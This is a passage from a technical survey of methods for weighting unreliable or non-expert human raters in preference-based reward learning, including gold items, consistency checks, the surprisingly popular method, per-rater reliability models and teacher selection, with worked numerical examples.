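*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning from preferences. Every member of a crowd compares the same two clips of a simulated robot, and the system combines their votes into one label before training the reward model. It weights the votes using an existing technique, the spectral meta-learner. If we code votes as +1 and −1, the product of two independent raters' votes averages (2p − 1)(2r − 1), where p and r are their accuracies. We can therefore estimate the raters' accuracies from a table of these averages for all pairs. The technique uses the entries of the table's leading eigenvector as the raters' weights.

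The team simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 members, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points, and the advantage was larger when members varied more in ability. They were also more accurate than the best single member in nearly all crowds. The researchers then trained robots on labels from a crowd whose weighted labels were about 4 points more accurate than its majority votes. Robots trained on the weighted labels performed better than those trained on majority votes in all three walking and running tasks, and in two tasks they did almost as well as robots trained on perfect labels. With a crowd whose two kinds of label were about equally accurate, the robots' performance differed little.

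These experiments used only simulated users, each of whom labelled every pair. The method also assumes that most users share the correct goal. In the five-rater example, most raters share a mistake, and the eigenvector gives each expert half the weight of a non-expert, so the non-experts win every disputed pair by 3 to 1 in weighted votes.

Chhan and colleagues also show a more promising use of the weights, which is to identify groups of users with different goals. Of 150 simulated users, 110 wanted a robot to run forward and 40 wanted it to jump. The weights formed two clusters, and combining the votes within each cluster gave labels with about 1% error for the minority and none for the majority. This worked only while the robot's behaviour forced a choice between the two goals. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups stopped disagreeing and the clusters disappeared. The same technique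 could separate experts from non-experts, but a developer would still need outside information to know which cluster contained the experts.

### Gold items

Gold items supply that information. If a rater is right either 60% or 90% of the time, 20 gold items with a pass mark of 16 will usually show which. The weaker rater has a 5% chance of passing, and the stronger one has a 4% chance of failing. With 10 items and a pass mark of 8, those chances are 17% and 7%. With 40 items and a pass mark of 32, both are below 2%. Smaller differences in accuracy take more items to detect. Using the rough GPQA estimates of 77% accuracy for experts and 56% for non-experts, it would take about 50 items to tell the two apart with both error rates near 5%. Each kind of question needs its own set of gold items.

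The choice of items matters as much as their number. If the developer draws them from the 60 pairs on which all five raters agree, everyone scores 100% and the test can't distinguish between them. Twenty items drawn at random from all 100 pairs would include about eight disputed ones, enough to identify the non-experts. Chen and colleagues suggest that a project without experts could treat a pair as gold if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree. But if at least 90% of them made the same mistake, it would enter the answer key, and the test would penalise raters who answered correctly.

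When a developer adds the known answers to the Dawid-Skene calculation as fixed labels, the calculation's starting point also matters. In the five-rater example, seven gold items among the disputed pairs are enough to give the correct solution the higher likelihood. But if the calculation starts from the majority's choices on the remaining pairs, it still settles on the non-experts' answers, even with ten gold items. Starting from each rater's score on the gold items avoids this, as in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

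Raykar and colleagues use outside knowledge in another way, by giving the model a prior that certain raters are accurate. In effect, the prior adds imaginary correct answers to those raters' records. To outweigh the non-experts' agreement, it would have to add about 104 correct answers and no errors for each of the two experts. Testing the non-experts on disputed pairs takes far less information than setting a prior this strong.

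### Expert spot checks

A developer can have an expert relabel a random sample of each rater's work instead of preparing gold items. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how large that sample must be. They model a rater who considers a share η of pairs carefully and labels the rest at random, and they test whether η is 100% or some lower level such as 80%. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test needed roughly 100 to 500 pairs per rater. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could have them label the data instead, and that someone would still have to assess the experts.

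The samples must be large because many pairs are close calls. If careful people prefer one answer only 60% of the time, a careful rater agrees with the expert on 52% of such pairs and a coin-tosser on 50%. On a factual question that both rater and expert can answer with 95% accuracy, the figures are 90.5% and 50%, so a few dozen checks would distinguish the careful rater from the coin-tosser. The pessimistic estimates therefore apply mainly to matters of taste. For factual labels, finding a checker who can verify the answers is harder than collecting enough checks.

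### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper check that needs no expert. The developer shows some pairs to the same rater twice and counts how often the two choices match. In their model this happens with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ allows for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. With δ = 0.1, a rater who always pays attention matches their earlier choice 95% of the time, and one who guesses on half of the pairs 72.5%. When most pairs are close calls, this check needs fewer samples than an ideal expert test.

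However, the consistency check measures care rather than competence. A rater who always picks the more confident answer is perfectly consistent, as are all three non-experts in the five-rater example if they keep making the same choices. The non-experts in the 20/80 pool pick the confident answer 65% of the time. If they choose independently each time, they match their earlier choice only 54.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the experts, so they can be identified. If each person always finds the same answers convincing, they match their earlier choice every time and pass the check. Liu, Wang and colleagues go on to design bonus payments based on such checks, but a rater could earn the full bonus by always choosing the longer answer.

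In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters are inconsistent by finding cases where one person had rated nearly identical material more than once on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, and in 35.7% of cases in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation between raters, so a developer could not have screened out the inconsistent ones in advance.

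Filtering out inconsistent raters can change the results considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, perhaps partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The difference doesn't show that their scores were more accurate. The researchers leave open whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

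They also state that repetition cannot detect consistent errors. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant something else will pass every consistency check, and so will a non-expert who takes a confident tone as a sign of correctness. Filtering by consistency could even make shared error worse, by removing raters who guess at random and keeping those who reliably follow tone.

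### Asking raters to predict the vote

The checks so far use raters' answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, also ask raters to predict others' answers, and select the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Prelec's reasoning, given in Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, is that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups, so errors are not simply noise. Someone with the rarer evidence often also knows the common belief, and can predict that most people will get the question wrong.

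The main example is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most respondents said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual vote, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

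Prelec and colleagues use a model with ideal respondents to show why this works and why weighting votes by confidence does not. Everyone in the model knows how the vote would split if the statement were true and if it were false, but not whether it is true. Prelec and colleagues compare the Philadelphia statement with a true one, that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia (false) | Columbia (true) |
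|---|---|---|
| "Yes" votes if the statement is true | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if it is false | 67% | 17% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Average predicted "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

In both cases the "yes" voters are 67% confident and the "no" voters 83%. The votes are also the same, but the correct answers differ, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predicted vote always lies between the two possible splits, and the actual vote matches one of those splits, so the correct answer gets more votes than predicted. With enough respondents of this kind, the method always finds the answer their combined evidence favours.

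For the screening question, suppose that 20% of raters correctly answer 9% and expect 75% of people to choose 99%. The other 80% choose 99% and expect 90% to agree with them. The average prediction for 99% is 87%, but its actual share is 80%, so 9% is surprisingly popular. With these invented figures, a random group of five raters finds the correct answer 67% of the time, because one expert in the group is enough to make 9% surprisingly popular. A majority vote of five would be correct 6% of the time. With 100 raters, the method is right about 99% of the time.

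This depends on the non-experts being overconfident about the vote. If they found the vote too hard to predict and guessed a 50:50 split, the average prediction for 99% would be only 55%, and the wrong answer would be surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that uninformative predictions move the result towards the majority's choice. In this example, the correct answer wins only if the non-experts expect more than 81% of raters to agree with them.

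In the experiments, people answered questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of artworks. Over 490 items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which the researchers recorded confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but this difference was not statistically significant.

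The new method reduced errors by 48% on state capitals, where there is a well-known false belief to predict, but by only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split. The art test more closely resembles a panel of experts with a shared bias. A typical professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, but the majority vote was that high only 10% of the time, because the professionals all relied on the same knowledge that expensive works are rare. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

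The method can also favour a mistaken minority if raters predict each other's answers badly. Suppose 5% of raters hold a false belief and know that 95% disagree with them, while the other 95% expect 99% agreement. The average prediction for the correct answer is 98.8% but its actual share is 95%, so the false belief is surprisingly popular. A developer would therefore want to test the method on gold items before relying on it. The method also requires several raters per pair and an extra question for each rater.

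## Reward models that fit a reliability value for each rater

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a developer cannot compare how different raters voted on the same pair. A reward model trained on everyone's labels can instead predict which answer people would tend to choose, even on a pair that only one person has labeled. A rater whose choices usually match these predictions looks reliable.

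Suppose one rater labels questions about medical screening, another labels questions about false alarms in spam filters, and they share no pairs. If the reward model represents the two kinds of answer similarly, training on the first rater's labels still changes its predictions for the second rater's pairs. The developer fits the reward and a reliability parameter for each rater together, which requires no extra information except a record of who gave each label.

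### Two formulas for an unreliable rater

Let d be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. The scaled formula multiplies this difference by the rater's reliability parameter:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ( β_k d ).

When a rater's reliability β is 1, the model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at a negative β the rater tends to choose the answer with the lower score.

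The reversal formula is the one in Crowd-BT, where q_k is the probability that the rater reports the model's ordering instead of its opposite:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = q_k σ(d) + (1 − q_k) σ(−d).

The two formulas differ on obvious pairs. The table compares two raters who are equally accurate when the better answer leads by 1 point.

| Lead of the better answer | Scaled, β = 0.5 | Reversal, q = 0.765 |
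|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 62% | 62% |
| 4 points | 88% | 76% |
| 8 points | 98% | 76% |

The scaled formula describes a rater who has trouble seeing small differences in quality but still sees large ones. The reversal formula describes a rater who misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button about a quarter of the time, even when one response is obviously better.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) assumes that a rater makes an informed judgment with some probability and otherwise guesses. This is equivalent to the reversal formula with q limited to 0.5 or more. For example, a rater who is informed 80% of the time has q = 0.9. In a test with real raters who compared compressed images and had not been screened for quality, this method ranked the reference image first, while ordinary Bradley-Terry and a version of Crowd-BT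 did not.

### When the fitted value rises, shrinks or turns negative

Let y be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if they chose B. Under the scaled formula, one label contributes

y log σ(βd) + (1 − y) log( 1 − σ(βd) )

to the log-likelihood. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and that of log(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z). The slope with respect to β is therefore

y(1 − σ(βd))d − (1 − y)σ(βd)d = ( y − σ(βd) ) d,

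summed over all the rater's labels. The bracket is the difference between what the rater did and what the model expected, and d weights it by the size of the score gap. Training raises β when the rater picks the higher-scoring answer more often than the current β predicts, and lowers it when they do so less often. If the rater's choices have nothing to do with the scores, β shrinks towards zero from either side.

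At β = 0 the slope is half of

(total score gap on pairs where the rater agrees with the reward) − (total score gap on pairs where they disagree).

With the scores held fixed, the log-likelihood has a single peak in β, so the best-fitting β has the same sign as the total gap on pairs where the rater agrees with the reward minus the total gap on pairs where they disagree. A few disagreements over large gaps can outweigh many agreements over small ones. For example, a rater might agree with the reward on 40 pairs with a gap of 1 point and disagree on 10 pairs with a gap of 5. They agree 80% of the time, but the gaps total 40 points for agreements and 50 for disagreements, so the best-fitting β is slightly negative. The reversal formula limits how much any one pair can count, and it gives the same rater a q of about 0.69.

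If the reward model has learned a popular misconception with high confidence, it can assign an expert a low reliability value, because the expert disagrees with it on the pairs where the gap between its reward scores is largest.

The reliability parameter β in turn controls the rater's influence on the reward. The gradient of the log-likelihood of a label y with respect to the score difference d is β(y − σ(βd)), so labels from a rater with a β near zero have little effect, and labels from a rater with a negative β move the score difference away from the rater's stated preference.

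### Why the labels cannot fix the scale or the sign

The scaled formula depends only on the product of β and d. Doubling every score and halving every β therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of every score and every β. The developer can resolve the first ambiguity by picking a scale. The second is harmful because the labels fit the reversed reward exactly as well as the correct one, and the reversed reward trains the model to give the worst answers.

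Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove that the only other ambiguity is a constant added to all scores, provided that the comparisons link all the items into one connected network and chains of shared pairs link all the raters. Data with one label per pair fail the second condition. Preference labels for language models also fail the first, because each label compares answers to a single prompt. In such data the links have to come from the shared reward model, and Hosseini and colleagues note that their proof does not cover this case.

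These methods fix the scale of the reliability values by dividing each one by the largest absolute value, and choose the sign by assuming that most raters are right. All raters start with equal reliability, and the reward model starts by giving every item the same score. The first training step is therefore close to an ordinary pooled fit, which follows the majority, and later steps raise the reliability of raters who agree with that fit.

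The test used simulated raters who were reliable (β = 1), noisy (β = 0) or reversed (β = −1). No two raters judged the same pair. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction over 200 runs, both for this method and for a version whose initial scores were large and random.

| Raters | Equal initial scores | Large random initial scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 noisy | 100% | 18% |
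| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

If the initial scores are large and random, the first update favours raters who happen to agree with an arbitrary ranking. When the initial scores are equal, the outcome depends on whether reliable raters outnumber reversed ones, and noisy raters matter little. In groups of ten, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. It did little better than chance when the two were equal in number, and it failed when there were more reversed raters.

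A developer who doubts the majority needs outside evidence, such as a few gold items, to check whether the reward ranks answers correctly. Requiring every rater's reliability β to be positive also removes the sign ambiguity, but it assumes that no rater tends to prefer the worse answer.

### TriTrust-PBRL and simulated robots

Hosseini and colleagues call their method TriTrust-PBRL, where PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning. They added it to PEBBLE, a system that trains a robot while learning a reward from comparisons of short stretches of its behaviour. In three of their four tasks, four simulated raters labelled separate sets of pairs.

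With one reversed rater among the four, a robot arm trained with TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time in a task called Sweep-Into. An ordinary training algorithm that used the true reward reached 100%. PEBBLE, which weights all raters equally, stayed near zero. The best competing method, which filters out suspicious labels, reached roughly half of TriTrust's rate. In a running task, TriTrust scored about 800 and the best competitor at most 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth rater was noisy instead of reversed.

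A reversed rater can be more useful than a noisy one. In a walking task with five raters and 500 labels, a group of two reliable, two noisy and one reversed rater led to a score of 533. Replacing the reversed rater with a third noisy one lowered the score to 263. The advantage appeared in three of four such comparisons and had disappeared by 3,000 labels.

On the same task, TriTrust with its scaled formula held a score of about 950, while a version with the reversal formula levelled off at around 850 and later dropped to about 700. However, the simulated raters were defined by β values, which suits the scaled formula. TriTrust also had an extra weight that suppresses raters with low reliability, and without that weight it levelled off at about 550.

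The team simulated all the differences between raters in these experiments and measured success by the tasks' true rewards. The results therefore show that the method can recover a known objective, but the experiments did not involve factual claims or people who misjudge them.

### Real workers and known answers

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested the scaled formula on real people. Their method limits β to between −1 and 1 and finds a score for each item in a fixed collection, so it does not learn a reward that applies to new answers. It alternates between estimating how informative each comparison is and updating the scores and reliabilities. The update for a rater is

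β = Σ d / ( 2 Σ κ d² ),

where d is now the score of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, and κ is a positive weight from the previous round. The numerator is the total lead of the items the rater chose, so the sign follows the same rule as before.

In the larger of two datasets, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 face photographs, each time choosing the older person. The true ages were known. The second dataset contained the reading-difficulty comparisons already used to test Crowd-BT. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method ranked correctly.

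| Method | Age of faces | Difficulty of passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Reversal formula (Crowd-BT) | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Scaled formula, earlier fitting method | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Scaled formula, Shejole and colleagues | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On this test of factual correctness, which has real differences between raters, fitting reliability improved the ranking of faces by only 0.2 percentage points. One reason may be that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold items with large age gaps. Each formula came first on one dataset, so neither was clearly better. The new method's main advantage over the earlier scaled one was speed, as it took 7 seconds on the faces instead of 83.

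Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers to the face data until spammers made up 44% of the raters. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some reversed the true order. The scaled methods held up best, while ordinary Bradley-Terry lost much of its accuracy. None of the spammers behaved like a non-expert who judges most faces correctly but, like everyone else, misjudges people who look young for their age.

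### Reliability in language-model training

*RE-PO* brings the reversal formula to language models. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct and use it as a soft label for training. If p is the probability that the current model assigns to the rater's choice, and q is the rater's estimated reliability, the soft label is

w = pq / ( pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ).

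The method then updates the language model and sets each rater's q to the average w of their labels. If a rater has q = 0.9 and the model assigns their choice a probability of 50%, the soft label is 90%. If the model assigns the choice a probability of 5%, the soft label is 32%.

This changes which labels have the most influence. A label's influence on the model is the soft label minus p. In ordinary training the target is 100%, so a choice with a probability of 5% has an influence of 0.95, compared with 0.27 in RE-PO. As long as q is above one half, the label still moves the model toward the rater's choice, but weakly. That is useful if the surprising choice was a slip. But if an expert chose the correct answer to the screening question after the model had learned to prefer the answer 99%, RE-PO would discount the label most useful for correcting the model.

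Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities match the true preferences. That condition may not hold when raters share an error, because a model trained on their pooled judgments may have learned the same mistake. In a controlled test, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities, but the team had created the unreliable raters by adding artificial noise to copies of one dataset.

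RE-PO's main experiments did not involve differences between raters, because the data had no rater identities. The method treated all labels as coming from one person and estimated a single error rate. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges which answer is better, adding RE-PO to DPO raised one model's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. About 60% of that gain depended on starting q at 0.9, since three other starting values gave win rates of about 31%.

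They also trained on MultiPref, whose training data has labels from 227 identified people, so the differences between raters were real. The adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. This benchmark measures preference, so the gains do not show that the answers became more accurate. A direct check would be to see whether the method gave MultiPref's expert annotators higher reliabilities than its crowdworkers.

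*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a related method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. The method estimates how reliable the raters are, infers the label most likely to be right and gives more weight to pairs on which raters agree. The abstract reports better results than widely used methods on alignment benchmarks, but it mentions no test of factual correctness and does not specify whether the differences between raters were real or simulated. In the 20/80 pool, the votes on conflict pairs are almost evenly split, so the method would give these pairs little weight. This would limit the damage but also discard what the experts knew. If nearly all the non-experts chose the wrong answer, the pair would count as one of agreement and get more weight.

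On open-ended prompts, a rater may also get a low reliability value without making errors. Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues coded in MultiPref concerned length, format and other aspects of style, so a rater with unusual tastes would match the shared reward less often and lose influence. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Balancing Quality and Variation* that, on subjective tasks, annotator-filtering methods designed for questions with a single right answer often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers.

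### The same formula for AI judges

Researchers also use the scaled formula to combine verdicts from language models that compare other models' answers. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) allow only positive reliabilities because they think AI judges differ in how finely they can tell answers apart but rarely rank them in reverse. On Chatbot Arena data, their ranking of models correlated at 0.996 with one based on human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally.

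Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, examined what the fitted values measure. Across eight AI judges of news summaries, reliability correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It correlated less strongly, at 0.72, with how well the judge agreed with people. For agreement on consistency with the source article, the aspect closest to factual correctness, the correlation was 0.54. Eight judges are too few for precise correlations, but this pattern is expected when reliability is fitted without any correct answers. The team cautions that better agreement does not mean the judges' shared biases have gone.

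### Reliability parameters in the 20/80 pool

None of these studies tested expert and non-expert raters on conflict pairs, but the 20/80 pool shows how the scaled formula would behave. Experts in that pool follow only correctness and non-experts follow only tone, so no single reward describes both groups. The formula would either fit scores that measure correctness and give the non-experts a β of zero, or fit scores that measure confidence and give the experts a β of zero.

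The likelihood favours the solution that explains more of the labels. Compared with a coin toss, the correctness solution improves the log-likelihood by 0.49 for each expert label on a pair that differs in correctness, and the confidence solution improves it by 0.046 for each non-expert label on a pair that differs in confidence. Both kinds of difference are equally common in the example, so weighting these gains by the shares of expert and non-expert labels gives 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.099 for correctness and 0.8 × 0.046 = 0.037 for confidence. The likelihood therefore favours the correctness solution, which puts the correct answer to a conflict pair 2.94 points ahead, whereas the pooled reward put it 0.12 points behind. About 8.5% experts would be enough to put the correct answer first, compared with 25% under the pooled reward.

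This improvement comes from the non-experts being hard to predict. If they picked the confident answer 80% of the time instead of 65%, each of their labels would contribute 0.19, for a total of 0.15 against the experts' 0.099. The fitted reward would then measure confidence, and the experts' labels would have no influence on it. On a conflict pair, the wrong answer would lead by 1.39 points, compared with 0.62 under simple pooling. Fitting reliability therefore helps when non-experts follow tone loosely but hurts when they follow it closely, unless experts make up at least 28% of the pool.

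### Raters who are wrong only on conflict pairs

The non-experts in the 20/80 pool know nothing about correctness. More realistic non-experts get easy questions right and make the same mistakes on misleading ones. For example, the three non-experts in the earlier group of five matched the two experts on 60 pairs and chose the confident wrong answer on the other 40. These three are neither noisy nor reversed, because their choices are perfectly predictable and they are right on most pairs.

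The votes alone still favour these non-experts. The scaled formula has the same form as GLAD, with the score gap in place of the question's easiness, and GLAD fitted this group better on the assumption that the non-experts were right. A few easy gold items would rule out a reward with every sign reversed, but they would not help choose between the two solutions, which both rank the easy pairs correctly and differ only on the conflict pairs.

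Suppose a developer did start from the correct reward, with the same score gap on every pair. The non-experts agree with it 60% of the time, so they get a small positive β. The formula predicts that they are right 60% of the time on each pair, but they are always right on easy pairs and always wrong on conflict pairs. As a result, their correct labels get too little weight, and their wrong labels still move the reward towards the wrong answer.

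One simulation by Hosseini and colleagues comes close to this case. It combined three reliable raters with a fourth who reversed their own choices at different rates. When the fourth rater always reversed, the method gave them a strongly negative reliability value, which recovered the information in their labels. The value was near zero when they reversed half of the time and slightly positive when they reversed a quarter of the time. The method therefore gave the partly reversed rater less weight but did not invert their labels. It could not have done better, because the reversals were random. A non-expert's reversals depend on the question, so a developer who knew which questions were misleading could use all of that rater's labels.

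Down-weighting also fails when conflict pairs are rare. If they make up 10% of the data instead of 40%, the non-experts agree with the correct reward 90% of the time, but only on easy pairs that don't need an expert. If two experts are right 95% of the time and the score gaps are equal, a non-expert's β is log(0.90/0.10) / log(0.95/0.05) = 0.75 times an expert's. On a conflict pair, the three non-experts then have a combined weight of 2.2 against 2 for the two experts, so the next update moves the reward towards the wrong answer.

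## Expertise that changes with the question, and choosing whom to ask

A single reliability value cannot describe a rater who judges easy pairs correctly and follows tone on conflict pairs. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, therefore make reliability depend on the rater and the comparison together:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ( β_k(A, B) × d ),

where d is again the score of A minus the score of B. The same rater can then have a high β in one field and a β near zero in another. A developer who knew these values could weight existing labels by them, or could send each new comparison to someone able to judge it.

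### Four simulated specialists

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea with four simulated raters, whom they call teachers. The teachers compared short clips of a simulated robot, and each specialised in one region of the robot's possible states. A teacher's reliability was highest at the centre of that region and declined along a bell curve away from it. They used the learning system PEBBLE, which normally selects pairs of clips for which several copies of the reward model give different predictions. The table shows the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation.

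| How the system chose teachers and pairs | Walker walk | Cartpole balance |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, disputed pairs | 259 ± 186 | 396 ± 338 |
| Best-suited teacher, disputed pairs | 890 ± 95 | 756 ± 334 |
| Best-suited teacher, similar clips | 950 ± 21 | 580 ± 262 |
| Best-suited teacher, both criteria | 939 ± 71 | 794 ± 196 |

Choosing the best-suited teacher more than tripled the reward on the walking task. On cartpole, where the robot balances a pole on a cart, the gain was 360 points, or about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

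The last two rows cover pairs that no teacher could judge well because the two clips came from different regions. When raters label preferences for language models, they compare answers to the same prompt, but a prompt can still span two fields. For example, a question about whether a patient can deduct the cost of a treatment may need both a doctor and a tax adviser.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote the teachers' reliability functions by hand and gave them to the selection algorithm, so it did not have to estimate anyone's expertise. They say this would not be feasible with real people. The results therefore show how much perfect knowledge of expertise could help. They don't separate the benefit of choosing better teachers for each question from the benefit of weighting their labels better, because the random-teacher version also treated all labels as equally reliable. The experiment also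 left out errors that teachers share, because the simulated teachers came close to guessing outside their specialities.

### Reliability that belongs to a comparison

Labels alone cannot determine a rater's reliability, β, if it can take any value on any pair of answers. With one β per rater, the labels leave one scale and one sign undetermined for the whole dataset, but when β varies freely, the scale and sign are undetermined for every pair. For example, if 65% of raters choose answer B, then B could lead by 0.62 points with β = 1 or by 6.2 points with β = 0.1, or answer A could lead by 0.62 points with β = −1. A developer therefore has to restrict how reliability varies or estimate it from other evidence.

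*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. Knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases can all make the match worse. The paper reports that, in tests where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave factuality more weight than existing methods did. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) makes a similar change to the reversal formula by letting the chance of a flipped label depend on the comparison.

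An invented example shows how such an adjustment could move weight from style to correctness. Half of the answer pairs are about everyday questions and half are about technical ones. When two answers differ only in correctness, raters pick the correct one 90% of the time on everyday questions and 50% on technical ones. When the answers differ only in confidence, raters pick the confident one 55% of the time on everyday questions and 65% on technical ones. The table shows the fitted weights when β is 1 on everyday pairs and the developer varies it on technical pairs.

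| β on technical pairs | Weight of correctness | Weight of confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 0.85 | 0.41 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 11 |

The weight of confidence hardly changes at β = 0.5. Technical labels count for less, but the formula also treats each one as a weakened sign of a stronger preference, and the two effects nearly cancel. The weight falls to the level of the everyday pairs only at β = 0, where the technical labels drop out.

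The higher weight on correctness helps on technical questions only if a reward model trained on everyday answers can also score correct technical answers above incorrect ones. If it can't, discarding the technical labels removes a harmful signal without replacing it with a better one.

### Estimating expertise by field

A more restricted function gives each rater one value per field. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from answers that annotators supply instead of from comparisons. Each question has K fixed options. The method assumes that annotator i gives answer y with probability

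β_i × (model's probability of y) + (1 − β_i) / K.

Annotator i follows the model's prediction with probability β_i and otherwise guesses. With two options, this is the informed-or-guessing form of the reversal formula. Training fits the model and the β values together from the labels and the annotators' identities. When there are several fields, the β values form a table with one row per annotator and one column per field, instead of a single list.

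Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the table on two sets of science questions and one set of riddles. Each question had a label from one of three simulated annotators. The results below are for their largest model, which has 780 million parameters and reached 64.8% when trained on correct labels.

| What each annotator gets right | Ordinary training | REALM |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in one field, 10% in the other two | 54.9% | 61.4% |
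| 90% in two fields, 10% in the third | 61.5% | 62.4% |
| 90%, 50% and 10% in the three fields | 59.1% | 62.3% |

The gain was largest when each annotator knew only one field. The experiment gave the method each question's field, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

The team also used labels from real crowdworkers, but with one value per annotator instead of one per field. On a task of spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, with one label per comment, the medium-sized model's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4%. The training pool combined the 150 workers who agreed most with the known answers and the 150 who agreed least, so ability varied more than in an ordinary pool. On an emotion dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, the method made almost no difference.

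REALM sometimes succeeded when most labels were wrong. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, one simulated annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time, so 37% of labels were correct. The largest model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary training and 76% with REALM, close to the 78% it reached when trained on correct labels.

The labels could not have shown which side was right. The language model could probably already answer many of the questions correctly before training, which would have given the reliable annotator an early advantage. The effect of the settings supports this explanation. The medium-sized model's accuracy on PIQA was 41% when its β values adapted slowly and 66% when they adapted quickly. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the values have to adapt before the model learns the wrong labels. If the model had started out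 giving the same wrong answers as the mistaken raters, the same process would favour those raters.

Expertise is also hard to measure when a question has only two options, because a guess matches an informed choice half the time. On PIQA, the medium-sized model's estimate of β for the reliable annotator was 0.28, whereas an accuracy of 90% corresponds to 0.8. With three or more options, the estimates for that annotator ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. Preference labels have two options, so estimates from them are likely to be similarly weak, even if the ranking of raters is right.

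Ghiasvand and colleagues leave a finer version to future work, in which the language model represents each prompt as a list of numbers and each annotator has a matching list of skills. The choice of categories matters as much as their number. In the earlier group of five raters, the non-experts were right only on the easy pairs. If easy and conflict pairs were spread evenly over medicine, law and physics, each non-expert would score 60% in every subject, and separate scores by subject would add no information to a single overall score.

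### Paying for a comparison

Weights can only discount a poor label after the developer has paid for it. Choosing the rater beforehand can save that cost, but the developer has to decide how much a better answer is worth. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, express this choice as a hidden utility bandit. A bandit problem is one in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. Here the system also can't see the payoffs it receives. At each step it does one of two things:

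- It takes an option, observes which item comes out, and earns that item's hidden value.
- It pays a teacher to compare two items, and learns the teacher's choice.

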